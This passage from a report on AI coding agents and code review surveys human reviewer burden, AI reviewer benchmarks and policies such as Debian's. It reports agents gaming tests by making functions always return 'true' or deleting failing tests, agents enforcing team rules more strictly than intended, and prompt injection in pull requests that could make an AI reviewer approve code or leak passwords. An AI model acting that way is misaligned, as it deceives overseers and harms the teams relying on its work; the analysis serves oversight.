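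Each further attempt tends to achieve less, though, which is partly why Stripe stops after two CI rounds. At dotnet/runtime, Toub asked the agent to write tests for one library until they covered as close to 100% of its code as possible. The agent stopped at 71.8%, and four more prompts raised coverage only to 75.1%.

Human help seems more effective than asking the agent again, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Maintainers merged 86.2% of the decided pull requests to which a person had added commits and 55.1% of the others. This difference probably exaggerates the effect of human help, because people are more likely to work on changes they already want, and abandoned drafts get little help.

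A person can also approve a plan before the agent writes any code. The pull request is then no longer one-shot, but the review may add little work. Spending five minutes reading a plan saves as much time as it takes if it raises *p* by 0.10 in the first invented case, or by about 0.07 in the second.

For ordinary tasks at dotnet/runtime, the benefit of a short plan might have been modest. Microsoft had a language model classify why pull requests were closed without being merged. In 41 the agent had taken the wrong approach, and in 20 the team had rejected the design. These 61 were about 8% of all pull requests that had been merged or closed. In the merged ones, only 1.8% of human comments questioned the approach, while 45.3% suggested specific code changes, which a short plan would often not cover. But maintainers had learned to avoid giving the agent open-ended tasks, where a plan would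 presumably help most. One proposed feature went through 55 commits and 81 review comments before the team decided it didn't want the feature.

A mistaken approach wastes far more work on a very large job, and a few hours of planning take little time by comparison. Anthropic describes another of its engineers, Mike Krieger, moving a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The work had to pass eight checkpoints, three rounds of review by agents looking for faults, and a final comparison with the original. Sumner dismisses the idea of just telling Claude to rewrite Bun without mistakes, but he didn't test it, so it's unclear from his account how much the planning contributed to the result.

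## What agent-written changes demand of human reviewers

While checking whether a change is correct, reviewers also do several other things, and agents make some of them harder. The delegation formula treats review as only a correctness check, with *r* as the time it takes.

### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 developers and testers at Microsoft to rank their reasons for reviewing code. Finding defects came first for 44%, and improving the code, for example by making it easier to read, for 39%. Shared ownership, where more than one person knows each part of the code well enough to change it, came first for only 6%, and sharing knowledge for only 8%. But 16 of the 17 people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning unprompted.

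Bacchelli and Bird also classified 570 comments from real reviews. Only 14% concerned defects, most of them small slips in logic, while 29% suggested improvements. They think reviewers find few deep faults because understanding someone else's change is hard. Developers told them that reviewers who already know the files leave more detailed comments and notice subtler problems.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, and cites another Microsoft study with a similar result. Reviews in that study rarely caught deep logic errors and were mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. An AI tool that finds bugs would therefore replace only part of a reviewer's work.

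Code review at Google was meant to teach from the start. An early employee introduced it to make developers write code that others could understand, according to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018). Developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. All 44 developers in a small survey said that review at Google was valuable, but only two said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug.

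### Why reviewers used to keep up

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace with coding by luck, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. The team also learned how the system worked by reading one another's changes.

Developers at Google once had a small review load. According to the company's logs, the median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four between 2014 and 2016, and half of all changes touched 24 lines or fewer. In autumn 2016, developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week on review, or roughly 40 minutes per change. If the same people had produced three times as many changes of that size, review would have taken each of them nearly eight hours a week.

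Writing code by hand also meant that at least one person understood the change before anyone reviewed it. When an agent writes the change, someone has to make a separate effort to understand it.

### A survey of reviewers in summer 2026

The most detailed evidence on what has changed comes from a November 2026 study by Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large multinational company with widespread access to AI tools. The company is unnamed, but three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the work as an intern there.

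For the interviews, the researchers first approached the people with the heaviest review loads in two very large repositories, then added seven others to cover more ways of using AI for review. For the survey, they emailed 28,130 randomly sampled people who had commented on code at the company in the previous six weeks. About 9% responded between 29 July and 21 August 2026, or 6% counting only those who finished. The median respondent had ten years' experience and reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week.

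A random sample loses much of its value if the 9% who answered differ from the 91% who didn't. Developers annoyed by AI-written code may have been keener to respond, but the most overloaded reviewers may have had no time, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The results also rest entirely on self-report, and respondents had to compare their current work with their memory of reviewing before colleagues used AI. Newman and colleagues put these questions only to people who had worked in both periods and split most of the questions among them to keep the survey short, so most of the before-and-after figures come from about 240 to 320 people. These figures cover all AI-assisted code, not just the work of unattended agents.

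### How the burden arises

Sixty-two percent of respondents found it difficult to keep up with reviews, while 18% disagreed. Of the 825 who compared it with the time before AI, 56% found it harder now and 22% found it easier. The table shows what they encountered more or less often. The remaining respondents saw no change.

| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before | Overall change |
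|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request too large | 47% | 60% | 13% | More |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% | More |
| Review less thorough than intended | 35% | 47% | 19% | More |
| Extra time spent on poorly explained changes | 34% | 42% | 25% | More |
| Code that looks right but is subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% | More |
| Author can't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% | More |
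| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% | None |
| Code that ignores the project's conventions | 33% | 33% | 34% | None |
| Description lacks context | 33% | 20% | 47% | Less |
| Same mistakes across pull requests | 23% | 24% | 32% | Less |
| Author's response doesn't address comments | 14% | 24% | 31% | Less |

These answers measure how often something happens, not what share of pull requests it affects. Someone who reviews twice as many pull requests will see subtle bugs twice as often, even if agents introduce them at the same rate as people. If volume has grown as much as reviewers say, poorly tested changes probably make up a smaller share of pull requests than they used to.

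The most common complaint is about the size of agent-written changes, but subtly wrong code may do more harm. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but introduced a new fault in the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix. A reviewer has to know the product well to spot such a fault.

A reviewer who doesn't understand a change would normally ask the author. In Bacchelli and Bird's study, reviewers talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. But when an agent wrote the code, the author may not know the answer. One interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study often hears that the AI wrote the code that way and the author left it. Another ended up coaching the author's agent through review comments that the author just passed along.

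Reviewers also can no longer safely read a trusted colleague's code more lightly than a newcomer's. The colleague may not have read the agent's change, so their good record is weak evidence of its quality. One interviewee now gives every pull request the scrutiny that an intern's work would get.

Some of the pressure to hurry comes from management. Interviewees complained that leaders consider how quickly AI writes code but not how long people need to review it. Some thought that performance reviews gave more weight to counts, such as three pull requests merged a week.

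Agents readily write tests and descriptions, so more pull requests now include them, which probably explains why testing has not changed and descriptions have improved. But interviewees complained of tests that checked nothing useful and descriptions that listed what had changed but not why. A clear description may no longer suggest that the author understood the change, since an agent can write a good summary.

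Interviewees reported more repeated mistakes and more authors who failed to address comments, whereas the survey shows less of both. Most interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, and some worked on old code that AI tools handle badly. There may therefore be a smaller group of reviewers who are much worse off than the survey average.

The extra volume isn't confined to one company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. This sample isn't representative either, because the researchers recruited partly through LinkedIn and partly from projects that already received agents' pull requests.

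Rahman and colleagues also asked how willing reviewers would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed CI. For refactoring meant to leave the program's behavior unchanged, 52% were likely to accept a person's work and 20% were likely to accept an AI's. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than this gap, because the AI question always came second and its wording differed slightly.

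### Whether reviews are getting shallower

Public records can be used to partly check what reviewers say about their own thoroughness. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people in the AIDev data who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over seven months of 2025. Their approval rate for these pull requests rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of their reviewing to 36.8% in the later part. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone.

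Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers approve agents' work more automatically, out of habit, as their workload grows. But if agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers would find less to comment on, so approvals would rise and comments would fall even if people read just as carefully. The researchers found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence against better code as the explanation. But experience and date increase together for any one person and are hard to separate. They had no measure of code quality and say they can't establish the cause.

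*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite trend. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people. Both findings could be right, because people may be reviewing more of the changes but each one less closely. The studies also cover different months. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their results reverse depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

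### Judging design and intent

Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent (14% disagreed), and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a pull request addresses the right problem (15% disagreed).

Interviewees gave two reasons. AI tools now remove many small faults before a person looks at the code, which leaves reviewers more time for bigger questions. Some reviewers also have too much code to examine every line, so they have to choose what to concentrate on. The survey doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

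Some design questions also reach reviewers later than they used to. Among respondents, 44% said authors discuss design less before submitting, while 20% disagreed. An agent can build a trial version so quickly that some teams now review the design and the code together. This saves time if people are willing to throw the code away. But a reviewer under pressure to approve may accept a working change whose design they would have opposed at the start.

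In the shop's case, a reviewer concerned with intent might ask whether the gift-card field needs the same fix, yet miss that the change also removes spaces from the middle of a discount code. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reviewers who focus too much on higher-level questions understand less of how the code works, even when they review attentively. Their theory comes from 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, so it summarizes practitioners' opinions and still needs testing. It fits what developers told Bacchelli and Bird about the value of knowing the files.

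### Fatigue and mentoring

Newman and colleagues also asked 322 people how reviewing itself had changed.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| Review is less valuable for learning new coding approaches | 50% | 28% |
| Review is less valuable for understanding the codebase | 43% | 38% |
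| Authors take comments on their code less personally | 31% | 12% |

Answers about understanding the codebase were too evenly split to show a real change. One interviewee was reluctant to automate code review because reviewing was the main way to find out what was happening in the product.

Mentoring suffers when contributors hand review comments to an agent and learn nothing from them. One interviewee felt like a go-between for language models instead of someone who trains engineers. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, 54 of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about communication described reviews of AI-written code as blunter, more like a checklist or less educational. Some had stopped writing long explanations for what looked like unedited AI output, though they still helped newcomers who showed they understood their change.

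The blunter tone has some benefits. Reviewers spend less time softening criticism of code that nobody feels attached to, and minor points are less likely to offend.

The loss of teaching could have delayed effects. Agarwal and colleagues propose that shallow reviews and less practice at writing code produce less skilled reviewers, whose reviews are shallower still. Nobody has tested this. Newman and colleagues' survey provides little evidence about the people most at risk, since only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI-assisted coding arrived.

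### Who has to understand the change

Bakker (2026) argues in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews* that developers are responsible for the pull requests they open, whatever tool wrote the code. They don't need to know every line, but they have to know how the program's behavior changes and what the risks are, and they have to test the change properly. The pull request's description should point out the decisions on which they want an opinion. For the discount bug, the developer might ask whether any valid codes contain a space, and a colleague who remembers SUMMER 10 could answer at once.

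Reviewing agent-written changes is harder for open-source projects because their contributors are often strangers. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 281 policies on AI contributions and found that 83.3% allow or encourage AI-written code and 48.8% require contributors to disclose it. *You can contribute if you* (Robles, 2026) found that such policies aim to protect maintainers' attention, keep people accountable and preserve ways for newcomers to learn. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) includes some stricter rules. For example, the photo-storage project Immich asks people not to submit pull requests generated by a language model, because they tend to need so much back-and-forth.

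Disclosing that AI wrote the code does not show a reviewer whether the contributor understands it, and disclosure is difficult to enforce. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) reports that mentors in Google Summer of Code, a program that introduces newcomers to open-source projects, found it hard and sometimes impossible to tell who had written something. The paper recommends rules that require newcomers to understand their work instead. A mentor can check this by asking them to explain and demonstrate the work, which also helps them learn.

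A small study suggests that people who use agents don't always understand the code the agents write. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 33 students answered questions about projects in which agents had written both the specification and the code. 58% disagreed that they could explain any given part of the code to a colleague, and 55% could not modify it without the agent. Students who had read more of the code tended to know it better, but the link was moderate. Professionals may behave differently.

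Many reviewers look for signs that a person is responsible for the code before they begin reviewing it. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 65% were likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request with a vague or generic description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. One-shot pull requests can easily lack these signs, because the person who requested the change may never have looked at the result. At Stripe, that person looks at the change first, which gives it a responsible author but takes up some of the attention the company wanted to save.

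### AI tools as help for reviewers

AI can also help reviewers read code. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI for review. Of those asked about its effects, 78% thought it had improved their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse, while 68% thought it had made them faster and 11% thought it had made them slower. The most common use, at 79%, was to understand a pull request and decide where to look. Only 23% had let an AI tool post comments without checking them first.

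Yet people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try these tools. Adopting AI review hasn't been enough to remove the problem, though the same people might have fallen even further behind without it.

The tools also create work. Some users had these problems at least half the time: 54% found that AI comments had missed important issues, 53% found the comments too long or complicated, 28% found them difficult or slow to verify, and 46% worried that they had relied on AI and not looked closely enough themselves.

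### What reviewers say helps

Newman and colleagues asked respondents which changes to their team's work they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The table shows a selection.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% |
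| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Pull requests must be ready before review starts | 41% | 15% |
| Teams block pull requests that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Teams assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

On a separate question about managing their own attention, respondents chose setting aside more time for review and concentrating on selected parts of a pull request equally often. Reviewing a smaller area of the codebase was a close third, and the differences are too small to rank the three reliably. Among ways of using AI, respondents most often preferred that pull request authors run an AI review before asking a person to look.

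The rankings show which strategies reviewers prefer, not which ones work, as Newman and colleagues also note. They didn't compare review times or defects between teams that used a strategy and teams that didn't. A strategy may also rank low because few people have tried it, which could be true of training. Reviewers have a reason to favor measures that move work to authors, but a company pays for everyone's time.

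In the first invented case for the delegation formula, handing over a change saved time if more than 20% of results needed no correction. If the author also spends ten minutes reading each result and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 40%. It returns to 20% if this reading saves the reviewer ten minutes, or if it catches faults early enough to cut the average correction from 50 minutes to about 37.

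Writing down team knowledge takes effort, but the guidance can help with many changes because people, agents and AI review tools can all use it. The guidance needs care, though, because one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees found that agents sometimes enforced written decisions more strictly than the team had intended, which added friction.

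## Who approves the change: AI reviewers, humans or nobody

Some companies now let AI review tools approve certain changes in place of a human reviewer, and a few have stopped reading their code altogether. How safe this is depends on what AI reviewers miss and on whether anything else would catch it.

### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer sends the changed lines to a language model in a single request and posts the reply. A more capable one is an agent with a copy of the whole repository. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave such agents a pull request's title and description, the changed lines, and the project's code and history up to that point. Each agent could search and run the code, and ended by listing problems, most serious first.

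The agents mostly read code rather than running it. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study, ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. Some agents accepted a misleading description or code comment without checking it, and others overlooked how the rest of the project behaved.

On GitHub, an AI reviewer's findings usually appear as comments beside the relevant lines, sometimes with replacement code attached. In most teams, the author reads the comments and decides what to change. In the OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes, Codex, the agent that wrote the change, does this instead. It reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, edits the code, and repeats the cycle until they all approve. In the shop's case, a reviewing agent might notice that the gift-card field has the same bug, and the author's agent would add the missing fix before any person saw the change. This cycle can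 only remove faults that the reviewing agents can detect.

### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

Yang and colleagues built their test from bugs that people had found in 98 open-source repositories. In half of the 1,000 tasks, a reviewer had pointed out the bug before the project merged the change. In the other half, the bug got past review and someone reported it later. The researchers didn't tell the agents that there was a bug to find, and they counted an attempt as a success if any of the agent's top five comments identified it.

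Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, caught 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, from July, caught 71.9%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2% of those they had missed. These results can't show whether people or AI are better reviewers overall, because the researchers chose the bugs according to whether a human reviewer had found them. They do suggest that people and AI miss different bugs, so a change is safer if both review it.

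The agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories at one company. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can't recognise from the changed lines alone. The models may also have seen some of the public bugs and their fixes in training, but they can't have seen the private code. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI review through GitHub, though the best model in their test came from Anthropic.

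A second benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), gives a much lower figure. It traced 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified to the pull requests that introduced them, and the best systems found only about a third of the bugs. All of them had reached the main codebase, so the fairest comparison is with the 64.2% above. *CR-Bench-v2* used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and gave them the changed lines without tools for exploring the project, which could explain much of the gap.

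They also tested a commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. It found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the tool by how useful its comments were would probably be pleased with it and not realize how many bugs it missed.

Every model that Pereira and colleagues tested found more bugs when it criticised and revised its own review. Yang and colleagues improved detection by up to 5.8% by instructing agents to explore the code further, which cost 10% more. Using several agents together improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Large changes that mixed several kinds of work remained harder to review, and bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project remained harder to find.

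### False alarms and ignored comments

A useful reviewer has to accept correct code as well as catch bugs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judged correct code to be faulty and also accepted faulty code. Their explanations didn't reliably support their verdicts either.

Users report similar problems. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of respondents saw low-value AI comments at least half the time, and 35% saw inaccurate or incomplete ones that often. The survey also found that 32% regularly saw feedback that was wrong because the AI didn't know something the team had never written down.

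Developers still act on many AI review comments. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 54,700 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in popular Python projects. Developers had accepted about 71% of the comments that the researchers could classify (37,512 of 53,086). Comments that included replacement code were accepted most often, and long comments were accepted less often. When developers explained why they left a comment unresolved, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the design was deliberate.

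The 71% figure probably overstates adoption. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as accepted if someone had marked the discussion as resolved, which a developer can do without changing any code. They also cite a study in which 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved. It is also unclear which models wrote the comments, because they date the pull requests to 2023 or earlier, before Codex was sold as a coding agent.

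Accepted comments don't necessarily improve a review. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which expert developers started from AI-written reviews. The AI reviews helped them find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. This fits the finding that people who use AI for review have no less trouble keeping up with the volume of review work than people who don't.

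### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

If an AI author makes an error in 10% of its changes and an AI reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 2% of changes go through with an error. But if neither model can detect half of the errors, 5% of changes go through with an undetectable error, and another 1% go through with an error that the reviewer could have detected but missed. The total is 6%, three times as high, even though the reviewer still catches 80% of the errors it can detect.

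Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. The table assumes that each reviewer catches 80% of the visible errors, independently of the other reviewers.

| AI reviewers | Changes with an error, if no errors are shared | Changes with an error, if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2% | 6% |
| Two | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Three | 0.08% | 5.04% |

The numbers above are invented, but agents do make mistakes together. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against such findings, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a serious flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. This was a false alarm rather than a missed bug, but it shows that agreement between agents can be very weak evidence.

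Models can make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, in which case a reviewing model from another company may help. They can also make the same mistake because they read the same incomplete information. In the shop's case, any reviewing model, even one from another company, may approve a fix that breaks SUMMER 10 if it reads the same vague issue as the agent that wrote the fix. Giving the reviewing model a list of the codes the shop has issued would solve this.

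The benchmarks don't measure well how a model reviews its own code. The changes in Yang and colleagues' test date from 2015 to 2026, so people presumably wrote most of the bugs. A model that catches 72% of the bugs in people's code may catch a smaller share of the bugs in code it wrote itself.

### The case for merging unread code

*The End of Code Review* (June 2026) makes the fullest argument for removing people from routine review. It argues that when agents write code and people approve it, reviewers can't keep up and approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, so the company gets neither the speed of AI nor a real check. It proposes replacing human approval with test coverage requirements, security scans, and agreement between several independent AI reviewers, preferably built on different models. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which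 the law requires a named person to be accountable.

The complaint about hurried approval is fair, and many reviewers make it themselves. The paper's evidence that agents are ready to take over is weaker. The paper presents no new data and relies partly on agents' scores of more than 80% on SWE-bench, a test where maintainers would refuse many of the changes that pass. It also acknowledges that an agent may miss the kinds of weaknesses it tends to introduce, and that someone could hide instructions in a pull request telling an AI reviewer to approve it.

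StrongDM has gone furthest in practice towards removing human review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team there, founded in July 2025, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Willison (2026), a developer who saw a demonstration, compares the team's approach to a "Dark Factory", a factory that runs with nobody watching.

The first agents McCarthy's team used cheated on narrow tests, for instance by making a function always return "true". The team now relies on scenarios, which describe what a user would do from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase, where a coding agent can't rewrite them to suit its code. A language model estimates what share of the runs would satisfy the user. The scenarios run against working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so the team can run thousands an hour and test failures that would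 be dangerous on the real services.

This is a much better check than tests that the author's own agent can edit. But a language model judges the results. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* also points out that no human built the copies, so shared mistakes could still get through. McCarthy gives no defect figures. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, or $250,000 per engineer over 250 working days.

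Lopopolo reports that the team at OpenAI started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and used GPT-5 for the first code. Five months later, the repository had about a million lines of code, none written by hand, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. It grew from three engineers to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

The team replaced most human review with other checks. Agents can start the application, click through it, read its logs and record videos of a bug before and after the fix. Automatic rules limit which parts of the code may depend on which others. Few checks can block a merge, because the team finds it better to fix a mistake later than to wait.

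That trade suits a product whose users are mostly colleagues. The application had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers when Lopopolo wrote, and a bug in it would do far less damage than one in a payment system. Lopopolo reports no defect rate and doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. Agents now do this continuously, and a person can review most of their clean-up changes in under a minute.

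### The case for requiring a person

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* calls for a developer to approve every AI-generated change before it is merged, and rules out AI approval as a substitute. Approval is supposed to mean that the developer understands the change and takes responsibility for it.

Agents can be attacked through what they read. An outsider could hide instructions in a bug report, and an agent that opens it might follow them. An AI reviewer with access to a company's passwords could leak them after reading a malicious pull request. OWASP also warns that agents sometimes delete or weaken failing tests, so an agent's tests of its own code give no independent assurance.

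A human reviewer may not notice any of this. OWASP says review of agents' work most often fails because reviewers concentrate on the change they expected and miss edits to unrelated files, so it also recommends automatic warnings about deleted tests and unexpected files. The guidance doesn't measure how many faults human approval prevents.

Responsibility is a separate argument for human review, and it would apply even if AI reviewers were more accurate than people. Stanford Law School notes that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work, but at StrongDM nobody did. A company could make someone responsible for code that no one has read, but that person would have little basis for vouching for it.

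Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, are concerned that an outsider can now generate a contribution in minutes that takes them hours to assess. The software company's argument that human review is too slow doesn't help them much, because they would still have to maintain any code an AI reviewer approved.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. They closed the scheme permanently after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as real flaws below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote*. At that rate, they had to read more than 20 reports for each real flaw. HackerOne, which runs such schemes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because it could no longer sort through all the submissions. AI-generated pull requests create the same imbalance between the number of submissions and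 people's capacity to review them.

Some of the harm may fall on genuine newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been.

### Rules in open-source projects

In their first count, Hora and Robbes found written AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, according to Rahman and colleagues. As in the larger set of policies described earlier, most permitted AI-assisted contributions and about half required disclosure. 74% required human involvement.

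Debian's developers voted in August 2026 on eight proposals about AI tools, from a complete ban to a statement that the tools are acceptable if people use them responsibly (*General Resolution*, 2026).

Supporters of the ban argued that AI-written submissions from newcomers wear out reviewers, and that contributors who depend on AI never learn enough to replace the people who leave. Their proposal borrowed wording from Gentoo, another volunteer-run operating system, and from a discussion at GNOME about an application that had stopped accepting AI-generated contributions. The ban needed three supporters for every opponent, but 144 voters preferred it to "none of the above" and 257 preferred "none of the above" to the ban.

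Another proposal would have kept AI output out of Debian but let contributors use AI to research and analyse their work. Its author argued that people who generate material with AI leave others to do the extra checking. The proposal won a majority, 213 to 192, but lost to the responsible-use option by 251 to 139.

Under the winning text, contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it. Disclosing AI use is encouraged but not required. The text beat a stricter version, which said contributors should disclose substantial AI use, by 203 votes to 148. Anyone planning a large batch of automated changes should discuss it with the project first, and a person has to oversee the process.

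Newman and colleagues cite Debian as an example of required human review, but Debian's resolution makes the contributor responsible for that review and doesn't require a second reader. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* reports that the project added no new check and relied on the existing one, which people tend to cut short when the volume of code grows.

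Each kind of rule solves only part of the problem. Disclosure gives reviewers a reason to check a change more carefully but doesn't reduce their work. A ban might reduce that work, but maintainers often can't tell whether AI wrote a change, and supporters of Debian's ban admitted they were relying on contributors' good faith. Closing a channel to outsiders, as curl did with its payments, is easy to enforce but turns away people with something useful to report.

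### What companies do now

Many companies have adopted AI review faster than they have agreed on rules for it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about their review process.

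In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. With this arrangement, the author and reviewer are most likely to make the same mistakes. Only 14% had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% applied their guidelines inconsistently, and 42% let each team decide how to review it.

Most of these companies use AI review in addition to human review. Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But when asked how well they understand the code, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

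Respondents also disagreed about who would be responsible if one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who requested the change, and fourteen percent chose the person who approved it.

Some companies stop reading code because they run out of time, without deciding that it was safe. Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized company whose management told developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review doubled too, and AI review largely replaced human review.

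Most public projects rarely merge pull requests without review. Agarwal and colleagues found that in the median project, the share merged without any review was close to zero in every month they studied, for pull requests from both agents and people.

### Sorting changes by risk

A company can set different review rules for different parts of its code. Harjot Gill, chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes ship without human review. Gill would send changes to payments, access rules, database structure or interfaces shared between teams to an engineer who owns that part of the code, whether a person or an AI wrote them. CodeRabbit also tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If someone ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews all their changes until their record improves.

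OWASP adds files that ordinary users never see, such as the scripts that build and release a program. These scripts run automatically and often have access to passwords, so a one-line edit can do a lot of harm. OWASP also includes the instruction files that agents read, because a bad instruction there affects every later change.

Gill and OWASP sort changes by how much damage a mistake could do. Yang and colleagues recommend sorting by complexity, because AI reviewers miss more in complex changes. A company needs to consider both. The discount fix is tiny and easy to read, so sorting by complexity alone would let it through, but it affects what customers pay, so sorting by possible damage would send it to a person. A large reorganisation of an internal reporting page might be sent to a person if changes were sorted by complexity, but let through if they were sorted by possible damage.

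Sorting changes by how much review they need can also go wrong. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. If a language model sorts pull requests by their descriptions, a misleading description can lead to the wrong classification. Fixed rules based on which files a change touches are cruder but harder to get around.

### What would justify removing the human reviewer

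Suppose AI review lets errors through in 6% of changes, as in the example with shared mistakes, and a person who also read every change would catch a sixth of those. Human review then prevents an error in 1% of changes. If each review takes 15 minutes, preventing one error takes 100 reviews, or 25 hours. That is too long to spend preventing a wrong label on an internal page that someone could correct in an hour, but it may be worth spending to prevent an error that charges thousands of customers the wrong amount.

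A team could measure how often its AI reviewer approves faulty changes by having it record a verdict on each change while people review as before, without seeing the verdict. The team would then count the AI-approved changes that turned out to be faulty. It has to keep tracking these changes once they are in use, because human reviewers miss faults too. It can also test the AI reviewer on old bugs from its own code, as Yang and colleagues recommend, and should include bugs that its agents wrote.

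A team has to check many changes to show that serious faults are rare. If it checks *n* changes of one type and finds no serious fault, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. So it needs 300 clean changes to show that fewer than 1% have a serious fault, and 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% do. A busy company could collect 300 dependency updates fairly quickly, but it may never collect 3,000 changes to its payment code, where it would most want the stronger assurance.

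The results also go out of date. A new model may catch more mistakes, but replacing either the model that writes the code or the one that reviews it could change which mistakes they share. A team that stopped reading every change would need to keep checking a random sample.

The calculation leaves out what people learn from reading code. In *What's the Purpose of PRs in the Age of AI?*, Bennison (2026) finds AI reviewers very good at spotting problems and admits to adding less in reviews than a year or two ago, but still wants to read changes to understand them. A team loses little if it stops reading dependency updates, but if it stops reading changes to its main product, it may have nobody who can step in when the agents get stuck.

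Few companies have the records to make this case. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track nothing about code review.

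## Defects, upkeep and outages after merging

Companies rarely publish detailed defect records for their released software, so most evidence about merged agent code comes from public projects, where researchers can follow each line through later changes.

### Why faults are hard to count

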